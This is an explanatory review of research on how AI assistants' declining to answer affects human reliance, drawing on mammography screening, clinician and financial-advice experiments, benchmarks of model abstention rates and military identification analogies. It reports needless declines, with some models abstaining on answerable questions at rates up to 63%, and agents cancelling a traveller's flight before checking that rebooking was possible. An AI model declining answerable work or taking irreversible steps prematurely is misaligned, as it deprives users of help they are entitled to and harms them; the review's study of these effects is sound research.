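# How human reliance changes when AI assistants frequently decline to answer

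## What it means for an assistant to decline and for a person to rely on it

An AI assistant declines when it responds to a request without giving an answer. Designers build this in because assistants are sometimes wrong, and declining avoids giving a false answer. The person must then settle the matter alone or look elsewhere. At work, this person is often an overseer, someone responsible for checking the assistant's output or making decisions based on it. How often an assistant should decline therefore depends partly on how good its answers are and partly on what people do when it answers and when it declines. Engineers have studied the quality of the answers at length, but there is little research on how people respond to an assistant that sometimes declines, and most of it is recent.

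Breast screening in Germany provides a real-world example. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently, and a consensus meeting reviews any case that either finds suspicious. From July 2021 to February 2023, radiologists at 12 sites could choose to read mammograms in Vara MG, a program whose AI sorted the examinations beforehand. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women. The software tagged 56.7% of the examinations as "normal". For 1.5%, it had a suspicious finding that it showed only if the radiologist had already judged the images unsuspicious. It gave no prediction for the remaining 42% or so.

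A little over half the examinations in a radiologist's worklist were tagged with an answer, and the rest had no tag. The median reading time was 16 seconds for a tagged examination, 30 seconds for one without a prediction and 99 seconds for one with a suspicious finding. Much of that gap probably arose because the tagged images were easier. But the tags also changed how people organised their work. Some radiologists read all the tagged examinations in the Vara viewer, then switched to their old software for the rest. They did this for practical reasons, such as the Vara viewer's initial lack of a zoom function. Eisemann and colleagues had not planned for this and had to change their statistical analysis.

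### Kinds of decline

Engineers tend to use "abstention" for almost anything short of a plain answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the technical work on language models, places "I don't know", a cautious hedge and a refusal on grounds of harm on one spectrum. Its scheme scores each request from 0 to 1 on whether anyone could answer the question, how confident the model is in its draft answer, and how well the question and the draft fit human values. The system withholds the answer if any score is 0 and gives it if all three are 1. Otherwise, the designer chooses a rule for combining the scores, often a simple cut-off. This lets an engineer handle every case with one mechanism, but it is less useful for studying users because it groups together responses that leave a person in quite different positions.

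AVA is a research assistant that answers questions from a library of World Bank reports. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) describes how a checking model compares the claims in each draft answer with the documents. If too few claims have support, or the sources conflict too much, AVA replies that it doesn't know, gives a short reason and suggests another way to ask the question. This is an abstention in the narrow sense, which means the assistant declines because its answer is likely to be wrong or of little help.

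A refusal is a decline made because a rule or safety policy forbids the answer. For example, an assistant asked for a private person's home address may have it but withhold it. The user learns about the rules from a refusal but not about how hard the question was, whereas an abstention is a hint that the question needs care.

A hedged answer such as "Probably 1850, but check the archive" gives the person something to accept or reject, so it doesn't count as a decline, although Wen and colleagues would call some hedges partial abstentions. A clarifying question gives no answer yet. One AVA user wanted the system to ask more of these, for example by requesting a year, a particular mineral or a government agency when it found nothing on a region. Such a question is a decline for that turn, but the user can undo it with one reply. Anyone counting declines therefore has to decide whether to count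 turns or finished requests.

Some assistants are agents, which act as well as answer, and they can stop before acting. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a traveller who asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. A careful agent would check for a seat before cancelling. The models they observed cancelled first, found no suitable seat, and then reported that the rebooking had failed. A late "I can't" in response to a factual question wastes some of the user's time, but here the traveller has already lost the original flight. Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks, each with a sound task and a near-copy containing one flaw that should stop the agent. The best of 17 models, all from May 2026 or earlier, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs.

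Some systems decline by staying silent. In the German worklist, an examination without a tag came with no message. The missing tag could mean that the software had no confident prediction, or that it had rated the examination highly suspicious and would show this only later. A radiologist couldn't tell which from the list. In other settings, silence might also mean that the program has crashed. Liu and colleagues understandably don't accept silent halting as a proper abstention, but the person still gets no answer, so it counts as a decline for the purpose of studying people.

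### Coverage, error and how much assistants differ

An assistant that abstains needs an estimate of its chance of being right on each request. It abstains when the estimate falls below a set level, called the abstention threshold, and answers otherwise. The abstention rate is the share of requests on which the assistant abstains, and coverage is the share it answers. The error rate on answered items is the share of its answers that are wrong.

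Suppose an assistant receives 100 requests and declines some of them. The "abstained" row below shows how it would have done on the declined requests if it had been forced to answer.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 69 | 6 | 75 |
| Abstained | 11 | 14 | 25 |
| All requests | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Coverage is 75% and the abstention rate is 25%. If the assistant also refused some requests, the two would add up to less than 100%. The error rate on answered items is 6/75, or 8%, against 20% for an assistant that answered everything. A person has to decide the 25 declined requests. Eleven of those declines were needless, because the assistant would have answered correctly. It would have got the other 14 wrong, so the precision of declines is 14/25, or 56%.

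Raising the confidence threshold normally lowers both coverage and error, as long as the confidence estimates are reasonably good. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a method for image classifiers in which the user sets a tolerable error rate and the classifier rejects as many images as it must to stay within it. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the method guaranteed an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability while still classifying almost 60% of the images, where an error meant that the right label was not among the classifier's five best guesses. Coverage and error rate each mean little without the other, since an assistant that answers only one easy request in a hundred can have an error rate of zero.

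Current assistants make this trade-off very differently. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) reports on eight models that each answered 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science three times. Every question offered one right option, three wrong ones and an option to abstain. In a second version, a fourth wrong option replaced the right one, so abstaining was the only correct response.

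| Model | Abstained, right option present | Abstained, right option removed | Error on answered items, right option present |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | about 48% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | about 42% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | about 40% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | about 41% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | about 30% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | about 32% |
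| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | about 41% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | about 8% |

Wilcox and colleagues don't report the last column, but it can be calculated from their other figures to within a point or two. ChatGPT Astra's overall accuracy was 54.1%, the average of its scores on the two versions. It scored 74.1% on the second version by abstaining, so it must have answered about 34% of the first version correctly. It answered 37% of the questions in that first version, so roughly 92% of those answers were right.

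On questions that had a correct option, abstention rates ranged from 0.0% to 63.0%, and two models from the same company had the lowest and highest rates. A high abstention rate did not guarantee a low error rate. Claude Sonnet 5 abstained on nearly half the questions and still got about as many of its answers wrong as the Gemini models, which abstained on about 6%. Removing the correct option raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically clear for just two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. A model's abstention rate in this test seems to reflect a general tendency more than a reaction to the particular question.

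These percentages won't carry over to ordinary conversation. The test used a single prompt and offered the model an explicit "abstain" option every time, and no Arctic scientist checked the questions. Not every abstention in the first column is a needless decline, since the model might have chosen a wrong option if it had been forced to answer. The differences between models are still large enough to matter to anyone choosing one.

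The abstention rate can also change within a single product. AVA abstained on 40–70% of queries when its library held about 50 reports, and on fewer than 10% after the library grew past 4,000.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude towards an assistant, while reliance is acting on the assistant's output. Reliance is appropriate when people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on people making decisions with AI, treats trust and reliance as separate things to measure, because a person's attitude doesn't show whether they relied on the AI appropriately. Researchers have not agreed on one measure of appropriate reliance.

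The German radiologists sometimes followed the software and sometimes went against it. In examinations read with the AI viewer, they found 20 cancers that the software had tagged as normal. In 2,233 cases, the software showed them a suspicious finding they had passed over. They changed their assessment in 1,077 of those cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. A questionnaire about their feelings towards the software would not have recorded these decisions.

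People can even rely more on a source they trust less. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science who thought poorly of AI's accuracy but used it heavily. One called it terrible at maths but turned to it at two in the morning, when nobody else was available. The same students trusted their teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of looking foolish. The interviews show that this happens, but eight are too few to establish how common it is.

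People can rely on an assistant too much. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong and let participants answer "I don't know". People without AI used that option, but people with AI advice almost never did. Those with AI advice answered more questions, were right about a third as often as those without it, and felt nearly twice as confident. Paying participants for accuracy and penalising errors restored some of their caution, but not all of it.

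Eisemann and colleagues suggest that a milder form of the same bias may even have helped in screening, because a "normal" tag could make radiologists less likely to call back a healthy woman. The tag would have the same effect in the rare cases where it was wrong.

The opposite failure is disuse, in which people ignore, switch off or abandon a system that would have helped. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) describes a field study by Lebovitz and colleagues in which radiologists in two of three hospital departments found the AI's input so taxing to weigh that they stopped using it.

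Declining affects both failures. When an assistant withholds a wrong answer, people can't follow it blindly, but each decline also gives them a reason to go elsewhere. In interviews by Karnatak and colleagues, one AVA user said they would go to Google if the system kept replying "I don't know". The user was only predicting their own behaviour, and others in the same interviews welcomed the declines as a sign of honesty.

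In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, the human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer separated two ways of responding to a warning system. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014) defines compliance as the tendency to act when an alert sounds, and reliance as the tendency to hold back as long as no alert sounds. A radiologist complies by looking again because the system flagged a suspicious finding, and relies, in Meyer's sense, by moving on to the next patient because it flagged nothing. This report uses "reliance" more broadly to mean acting on an assistant's output, and refers to Meyer's narrower sense as "holding back when the system is silent".

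An assistant that sometimes declines fits this scheme fairly well. A decline works like an alert, because it prompts the overseer to do some work, and an ordinary answer works like the quiet state, in which the overseer may let things pass. This is only an analogy, because an answer gives the person something to read and judge, while a quiet alarm does not.

### The central question

In the example of 100 requests, an overseer who accepts all 75 answers gets 69 of them right, and then needs to decide at least 11 of the 25 declined requests correctly to match an assistant that answers everything. This calculation assumes that the overseer would treat each answer the same way whether the assistant declined 5 requests or 50. That may be true, but frequent declines might make the remaining answers look carefully vetted, so that people stop checking them. They might equally make the assistant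 look incompetent, so that people reject correct answers. In either case, the threshold for declining that looked best in the calculation would be the wrong one. The open question is whether changing how often an assistant declines changes how people treat the answers it does give.

Few experiments directly test how the rate of abstention affects reliance. Wolczynski and colleagues compared an assistant that abstained on some decisions with one that always gave advice, but did not vary how often it abstained. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) did vary the rate in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. Each of their 599 participants saw 18 responses, of which none, two or four were messages that the AI was unable to answer. (The researchers call these refusals, but they are abstentions in the terms used here.) Participants judged the remaining answers equally accurate in every group, and their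 overall opinion of the system didn't differ either. However, they only rated the answers and had no decision to make with them. The highest abstention rate was 22%, about a third of ChatGPT Astra's rate on the Arctic questions.

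## Predicting how people decide the cases the assistant declines

Anyone choosing an abstention threshold needs to know how well people will decide the cases the assistant declines. Researchers usually estimate this by simulation. They take cases that an AI and people have already decided separately, then count the AI's answer where it would have answered and the person's recorded decision where it would have abstained. The share of correct decisions is the team's predicted accuracy. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, cite several studies that supported abstention using such simulations. Researchers can try any threshold on the same records without running a new experiment.

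The forecast is right only if a person who learns that the AI has declined decides exactly as they would have with no AI. But knowing that the AI examined the case and gave no answer could change their decision. They might conclude that the case is hard and spend longer on it. They might also take the decline as a hint about the answer.

People may do worse on the declined cases than on the others, because an assistant abstains on the requests it is likely to get wrong, and people may struggle with many of the same ones. A forecast that assumes they do equally well on both may therefore be too high. In the earlier example of 100 requests, it would predict that an overseer who is right 80% of the time settles 20 of the 25 declined requests correctly. A simulation avoids this mistake if it uses decisions that people made on exactly those cases, but it still can't capture any effect of the decline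 itself.

### A test with wildlife photographs

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, ran what appears to be the first experiment on this assumption. The task was to say whether an animal appeared in a photograph from Snapshot Serengeti, a project that uses motion-triggered cameras to record animals on the African savanna. About seven in ten of the pictures are empty because heat or wind set off the camera. In the rest, the animal may be far away, camouflaged or half out of the frame.

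The AI gave each picture a score between 0 and 1 and abstained when the score fell between two limits. Bondi and colleagues searched for the pair of limits that made the human-AI team most accurate without passing too many pictures to people. In the simulation, the AI alone was right on 97.2% of pictures and an individual volunteer on 96.1%. A perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached 99.4%. The researchers chose an abstention rate of 1%.

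They then recruited 198 people online to judge 80 pictures on which the AI had abstained. Participants first completed a short training that included ten practice pictures with the AI's help. Each then saw 20 pictures in each of four conditions: with no message, with a message that the AI had deferred (the researchers' word for abstaining), with the AI's prediction, or with both. The researchers did not tell them that the AI had abstained on all 80. They chose the pictures so that the AI's prediction was right for half of them and pictures with and without animals were balanced.

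| What the participant saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No message | 58.4% |
| Only that the AI had abstained | 61.9% |
| Only the AI's prediction | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

(The last two figures follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues give for pairs of conditions.)

Telling people that the AI had abstained raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, so the assumption was wrong. The message gave no clue to the answer, because these pictures were as likely to contain an animal as not. Bondi and colleagues think people concentrated more because they inferred that the picture was hard, but the study didn't record how long anyone looked, so this remains a guess.

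Showing people the AI's prediction made them less accurate when the prediction was wrong. On pictures that the AI had wrong, people who saw only the prediction were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than chance, compared with 50.6% in the other conditions. Compared with no message, a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. People also relied on the prediction more when they were unsure. Agreement with the AI rose by 11.6 points among low-confidence judgements and by 4.5 points among high-confidence ones.

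Wrong predictions reduced participants' accuracy more than correct ones improved it, because people and the AI tended to fail on the same pictures. Without seeing any prediction, participants were right on 66.3% of the pictures the AI had right and on 50.5% of those it had wrong. Correct predictions could therefore fix only about a third of participants' answers, while wrong predictions could mislead them on about half.

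This overlap makes a person's average accuracy a poor guide to how they will do on declined cases. The volunteers in the simulation were right 96.1% of the time, while the participants were right on 58.4% of the declined pictures shown without a message. Part of that gap is artificial, because the researchers had deliberately filled half the set with AI errors and the participants were new to the task.

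The participants had just practised with an AI, so the "no message" condition does not quite show how people decide without one. Bondi and colleagues also doubted that their results would hold for other data, other ways of using AI or people with more expertise. They gave the same survey to two experts who worked with the Serengeti pictures. The abstention message helped both experts, but the messages combined slightly differently.

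### A test with clinicians

Jabbour and colleagues tested declines on 259 clinicians making decisions in their own field. The clinicians came from nine US states. Most were senior physicians, and the rest were mainly physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Each worked through nine written cases based on real patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. The three common causes of this condition are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease), and a patient can have any combination of them, or none. For each cause, the clinician rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be contributing, and then chose which treatments to give, if any.

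The clinicians judged the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. One group saw an AI score for every cause. The other saw the same scores, except that the message "the model defers to you" replaced some of them. The researchers, not the AI, chose which scores to hide. They picked 28 of the model's 135 predictions by hand, and the model's average accuracy on those 28 was 10%. The precision of declines was therefore about 90%, which makes this an idealised test of what happens when the assistant abstains at the right moments. Each clinician in this group saw about four declines among 18 predictions.

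The table gives the results for those 28 predictions, taken from a revised version of the study that appeared in 2026.

| | Before any AI | AI showed its mostly wrong prediction | AI declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition that was absent | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition that was present | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
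| Diagnosed a condition that was absent | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Missed a condition that was present | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Hiding the bad predictions brought unneeded treatments back to about the level before any AI, but clinicians still failed to give needed treatments as often as colleagues who had seen the wrong predictions. Missed treatments rose from 31% to 42%, a statistically significant increase. Overall treatment accuracy fell from 62% to 55% and missed diagnoses rose, but neither change was statistically significant.

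In the example of 100 requests, an overseer who decides 62% of the 25 declined requests correctly brings the team to about 84.5 correct decisions. At 55%, the team reaches about 82.8. An assistant that answered everything would get 80 right, so abstaining is still worthwhile, but the gain is more than a third smaller than expected. The total also doesn't show how the type of error changes. In a hospital, a missed treatment may be much worse or much better than an unneeded one, depending on the disease.

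These numbers warrant caution because the 2025 and 2026 versions give slightly different estimates and put different outcomes first. The 2025 version led with diagnosis, where accuracy fell from 66% to 56% with wrong predictions and recovered to 64% with declines. The researchers had registered diagnosis in advance as an outcome and used it to decide how many clinicians to recruit. The 2026 version leads with treatment, where the recovery is weaker, though the 2025 version had already reported the rise in missed treatments. But a reader who trusts only the outcome chosen in advance would conclude that declines nearly restored the clinicians' accuracy.

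Every clinician did the cases without AI first, so some of the change from "before any AI" could also come from tiredness or from practice with the form. Random assignment protects only the comparison between the two AI groups, and those groups missed treatments at almost the same rate.

The survey was supposed to show each clinician a given patient only once, but according to an appendix, some saw the same patient first without AI and later with it. Jabbour and colleagues repeated the analysis without the second encounters and found no effect on the results. They also discarded 13 responses from people who had finished unusually fast at an odd hour and did not reply when asked to confirm their medical training.

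### Why the clinicians missed more

Jabbour and colleagues suggest three explanations. Clinicians may have read a decline as a sign that the condition was absent. They may have given more weight to the causes with a visible score because those came to mind more easily. Or the decline may have made the case seem harder and led them to use slow, deliberate reasoning, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. Clinicians rated the cases as slightly harder, at 1.27 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.17 before any AI was involved.

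The slow-reasoning explanation doesn't fit the results very well. It predicts more errors of both kinds, but clinicians diagnosed absent conditions less often after a decline than before. The other two explanations both predict the observed shift towards "this patient doesn't have it".

The researchers had tried to prevent clinicians from reading a decline as a "no". Before seeing any declines, clinicians had to pass a check by choosing the statement that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". They could also return to the instructions at any time. If they still treated a decline as a "no", explaining it once at the start was not enough. The experiment can't separate this misreading from distraction by the visible scores, because almost every declined prediction appeared beside others that the clinician could see. The wildlife study had only one question per picture,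 so when the tool declined, there were no other scores on the screen to distract people.

The 2026 version also divides the clinicians by whether they had used such tools in practice before.

| | Before any AI | AI showed its mostly wrong prediction | AI declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions, prior users | 61% | 52% | 61% |
| Correct treatment decisions, others | 64% | 52% | 55% |
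| Missed treatments, prior users | 35% | 38% | 37% |
| Missed treatments, others | 30% | 43% | 43% |

The difference between prior users and the other clinicians is a good reason to run another experiment, but it is too weak to show that people learn from experience to treat a decline as neutral, or to support a training policy. Only 78 of the 259 clinicians were prior users, and only 37 of those saw any declines. Their accuracy after declines was 61%, with a confidence interval from 40% to 79%, and Jabbour and colleagues report no significance test for the difference between the groups. Prior users were also older and more often physicians. The groups differed little in diagnosis, where missed conditions rose from 40% to 45% among prior users and from 39% to 47% among the rest.

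### When a decline carries information

Treating a decline as a hint can be reasonable. Soldiers have for decades had to interpret a similar lack of an answer from devices meant to tell friends from enemies. A unit on the soldier's rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friend's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the target may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder is broken. One system for vehicles, the Battlefield Combat Identification System, lights a lamp in the gunner's sight for a friend and otherwise plays a voice message that the target is unknown. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, warn that a soldier can misinterpret a missing reply because it is ambiguous.

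Suppose half of all targets are friends and 20% of friends have a faulty transponder. Friends with faulty transponders make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of all targets, and non-friends make up another 0.5, so the device gives "unknown" for 0.6 of targets. The chance that an unknown target is a friend is 0.1/0.6, or about 17%, down from 50% before the query. The soldier therefore learns a lot from the missing reply, even though the device has not identified anyone as an enemy.

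The result depends heavily on who is in the area.

| Share of targets that are friends | Share of friends with a faulty transponder | Chance that an "unknown" is a friend |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 20% | 17% |
| 90% | 5% | 31% |
| 90% | 20% | 64% |

The device and its failure rate are the same in the second and last rows, but an "unknown" is probably not a friend in the second row and probably is one in the last. A soldier who has learned what "unknown" usually means in one place could therefore be badly wrong in another.

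An American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado, a friendly aircraft, after receiving no identification reply from it. The battery's system classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew fired in self-defence, killing both airmen on the Tornado. According to Gadsden and Outteridge (2006), the Tornado's identification system had a fault that the airmen didn't know about, and a reply would have stopped the Patriot system from classifying the aircraft as a threat. The inquiry also found other causes, including problems with how the Patriot classified targets.

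The same calculation applies to an AI assistant. A decline gives no evidence about the answer only if the assistant declines equally often whichever answer is true. That was probably not the case in the clinicians' experiment, where about half of the 28 hidden conditions were present, compared with roughly a third of all 135. (Both shares are inferred from the accuracy that Jabbour and colleagues report for always choosing the most common label.) A decline was therefore weak evidence that the patient had the condition. The clinicians couldn't have known this, but their judgments shifted towards the condition being absent.

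### What people do with "unknown"

Military experiments offer some evidence on how people handle this kind of message, although the devices were not AI assistants and a missing reply is only analogous to an abstention. In the experiment by Bryant and Smith, 24 volunteers guarded a checkpoint in a modified video game and had to shoot enemies but not friends, whom they could tell apart by uniform, weapon and way of walking. With a rifle-mounted aid that lit up blue for a friend, they shot fewer friends and hit more enemies than without it. An unlit lamp meant "not a friend", so the volunteers had little reason to doubt it. The result is about as good as such a device can achieve when a missing reply has only one meaning.

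The position tracker Bryant and Smith tested was a hand-held map that showed where friendly soldiers were. When they delayed its updates by ten seconds, an empty place on the map became unreliable, because a friend who had just moved there had no marker yet. Volunteers then shot many more friends. Telling them about the delay, as the researchers did in one condition, didn't help. They still couldn't tell which empty places on the map to doubt.

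Wang, Jamieson and Hollands studied a rifle-mounted aid that, like real ones, was imperfect. Bryant (2009) summarises their experiments for Canada's defence research agency in *Combat Identification (15au)*. The researchers worked out how ready each participant was to fire from the rates at which that person shot enemies and friends. They then calculated how ready the person should have been, given the share of enemies and the gains and losses from each outcome. The difference showed whether the participant relied on the aid too much or too little.

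Participants had trouble estimating how reliable the aid was. Those who believed it was more reliable trusted it more, and those who trusted it more relied on it more, but their beliefs, trust and reliance did not closely match its true reliability. When the researchers told participants the true figure, their trust and reliance became appropriate. This fits the calculation above, because working out what "unknown" means requires some idea of how often the device fails to recognise a friend.

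A later experiment in the same programme tested ways to display that reliability. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined the reliability with the identification than when it showed them separately. They also told friends from enemies better when the display showed reliability as a graphic that faded as reliability fell. Participants who saw the reliability with each identification didn't need to remember it.

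Telling people about an imperfection helped with the rifle aid but not with the delayed map. One possible reason is that the rifle aid's reliability gives people a single rule for every missing reply, such as "one in six of these is a friend". No single rule works for a ten-second delay, because the risk depends on whether a friend has just moved nearby. This is speculation, since the two experiments differed in other ways too. If it is right, telling users that an assistant "sometimes abstains" will help them less than telling them how its declined cases usually turn out.

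When the aid answers "unknown," soldiers also rely on what they already expect. Bryant describes an experiment without any aid in which 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village. After reading that there was a general threat, they reported more people as hostile and mistook friends or neutral people for enemies marginally more often.

There is little evidence from soldiers using real weapons. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003), twelve soldiers fired live ammunition while wearing goggles that let through different amounts of light, with an identification aid that was either 100% or 60% reliable. Both the amount of light and the aid's reliability had statistically significant effects. Twelve people are too few to show much about how individuals dealt with a missing identification.

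### Silence read as an all-clear

People may take silence as a sign of danger in combat but as a sign of safety in breast screening. Computer-aided detection, an older kind of mammography software, marks areas that look suspicious and leaves everything else blank. A blank area strictly means that the software found nothing to mark, which is closer to a negative answer than to a decline. But a reader looking at the screen can't tell whether the software examined the area and found it clear or was unable to judge it.

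Alberdi and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, asked 20 film readers to judge 60 sets of mammograms with marks from CAD software available. Half of the sets contained a cancer, and the researchers deliberately included many cancers for which the software's output was wrong. Another 19 readers judged the same sets without the software. Readers with the software detected fewer cancers on average, and the difference was largest for cancers it had failed to mark correctly. The two groups were different people, so differences in skill might explain some of the gap. But the pattern is consistent with readers taking the absence of a mark as a sign that an area was clear and searching it less carefully.

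In the German screening study by Eisemann and colleagues, the software left a large number of examinations untagged. Radiologists spent longer on these than on those tagged "normal", so they did not skip through them. But the untagged images were probably harder, so we can't tell from the reading times whether a missing tag changed anyone's judgement.

The alerts that the software held back until after the radiologist's own judgement give a second clue. Each one appeared after a radiologist had passed an examination that had no tag in the worklist, and some led to a cancer diagnosis. Some radiologists may have relaxed because they saw no tag, but they may equally have missed the same cancers without the software. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing how radiologists read similar examinations with and without the software.

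There is therefore less evidence on silence than on explicit messages, and it suggests a different risk. People who saw a message that the AI had abstained knew that the decision was theirs, but people who see nothing have to work out whether a person or a system has already checked the case.

### People's own "I don't know"

So far, the person has had to decide every case the assistant declined. Even when the assistant is right to decline, the team gains little if the person then guesses. Outside experiments, people can often decline too, by asking a colleague, ordering another test or admitting that they don't know.

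The experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues used questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, which are unlikely to be covered in a language model's training text. In one experiment, participants withheld an answer on 44% of questions when they had no AI, and on 3% when they could ask an AI that always gave a wrong answer. In a later experiment, the advice appeared on the screen without participants asking for it, and withholding still fell from 35% to 1%.

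In the same experiment, when participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one, they withheld an answer on 7% of questions with AI advice and 39% without it. In the two experiments where participants had to request the advice, the stakes led them to request it somewhat less often, for example on 4.5 of six questions instead of 5.3.

None of these experiments included an AI designed to abstain, but in the first one the AI accidentally failed to respond to about 10% of requests, possibly because it was overloaded. Participants withheld on 36% of questions without AI and 6% with it. The researchers then repeated the experiment with prepared answers so that the AI always responded, and this produced the figures of 44% and 3%.

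The 6% is roughly what one would see if people went back to their usual habits whenever the AI failed. If they withheld at the normal rate of 36% on the tenth of questions where it gave nothing, and at 3% on the rest, they would withhold on 6.3% overall (3.6 points plus 2.7). The match could easily be a coincidence, because the two experiments had different participants, not everyone asked for advice on every question, and a difference of three percentage points between separate samples is small. A technical failure also gives people no reason to think that the question is hard.

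Rather than just restoring old habits, a deliberate abstention by a capable AI might make people feel freer to admit that they have no answer either. This would help wherever a wrong answer is worse than none. It would do harm if the assistant declined needlessly and people then gave up on questions they could have answered. People might instead guess, because they have got used to always having an answer to give. The wildlife and clinical experiments don't show which response is most likely, because neither gave participants an explicit way to say "I don't know".

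Clinicians who were unsure about a treatment could leave its box on the form unticked, and the researchers counted that as a decision not to treat. Some of the extra missed treatments after the AI declined may have been withheld judgements. Missed treatments rose by 11 points, while missed diagnoses, which required a rating, rose by only 7. Withheld judgements would fit that difference, but it could also be chance. On a real ward, an unsure doctor might order a scan or call a specialist, and the patient might get the right treatment a few hours later. An experiment could measure how often people press an "ask someone else" button when the AI answers, abstains or is absent.

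## Predicting whether people accept the answers that remain

Frequent declines may also change what people do with the answers they still get, by making those answers look carefully vetted or making the assistant look weak. Declines might also help by sparing people some of the work of evaluating advice. Someone who has already formed an opinion has to compare it with the assistant's advice and decide which is better, and doing this for every case may tire them until they stop taking the advice seriously.

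Accepting more answers can help or hurt, depending on how well the overseer tells right answers from wrong ones. In the earlier example of 100 requests, the assistant gives 75 answers, of which 69 are right and 6 are wrong. Suppose that rejecting a right answer always leads to a wrong decision, and rejecting a wrong answer always leads to a correct one. An overseer who rejects seven right answers and three wrong ones makes 65 correct decisions (62 + 3), and would do better by accepting everything, which gives 69. A more discerning overseer, who rejects three right answers and five wrong ones, makes 71 correct decisions (66 + 5) and would do worse by accepting everything.

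### An experiment with financial advice

The most direct test so far comes from Wolczynski and colleagues, who asked 455 people online to make eight personal finance decisions with advice from an AI. Each decision had four or five options, of which two were good and the rest clearly worse. In one, participants chose among five accounts in which to put money for five years. Two accounts yielded about 5.0% a year, one paying 5% compounded once a year and the other 4.94% compounded twice a year, and the other three yielded less. For each decision, participants chose an option, rated their confidence, read the AI's message, and then kept or changed their choice. The researchers had prepared the advice beforehand with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it was usually 150 to 250 words.

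On the first two decisions, the AI agreed with good choices and corrected bad ones. On two of the next four decisions, picked at random, one group saw only the message "No advice available". The other group always got advice, but on two of those four decisions, also picked at random, the AI recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen, even if their own choice was just as good. On the last two decisions, the AI recommended a good option other than the participant's own choice in both groups, and the researchers counted how often people switched to it. Participants never found out whether they or the AI had been right.

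The AI's advice was always sound, so every abstention was needless and the precision of declines was zero. This let the researchers study the effect of abstaining separately from any improvement in the advice. But the instructions described an AI that offered advice only when it would be highly valuable, and called that advice "high-confidence, high-value input". The experiment therefore tested the combined effect of abstention and a flattering explanation of it.

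Participants had also rated their own financial skill on statements such as "I find it easy to understand financial information". The researchers call the 115 people with the highest scores experts, although people needed no qualification to be in this group.

| Share of recommendations accepted on the last two decisions | AI always advised | AI had abstained twice |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
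| Others | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Everyone | 64% | 64% |

(The last row is a weighted average of the other two.)

When the AI had abstained, acceptance was 15.1 percentage points higher among self-rated experts and 5.3 points lower among other participants. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant, but the drop among the other participants was not significant in the main model. That drop was significant in a further analysis that accounted for how readily people had accepted advice earlier, but this analysis was possible for only half the participants. Abstention may well make people who feel unsure of themselves less likely to accept the AI's answers, but this experiment doesn't establish that.

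A company that tested the two versions on all its users together might have concluded that abstaining makes no difference. The effects cancelled out almost perfectly here partly because the researchers recruited extra people with high and low financial experience. Their advice to analyse confident and unconfident users separately still seems sound.

The effect depended on how skilled people thought they were, and their actual skill didn't predict it. On the first two decisions, self-rated experts picked a good option about 79% of the time before seeing any advice, compared with 74% for everyone else. An employer's most capable staff may therefore not respond like these "experts" unless they also rate their own judgement highly.

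### Preventing a fall in acceptance

Abstention could have made the self-rated experts more willing to accept advice or kept them from becoming less willing. To find out which, Wolczynski and colleagues compared the experts' acceptance before and after the two groups' experiences diverged. They looked only at decisions where the participant had first chosen a poor option, because early in the experiment the AI recommended a change only in those cases.

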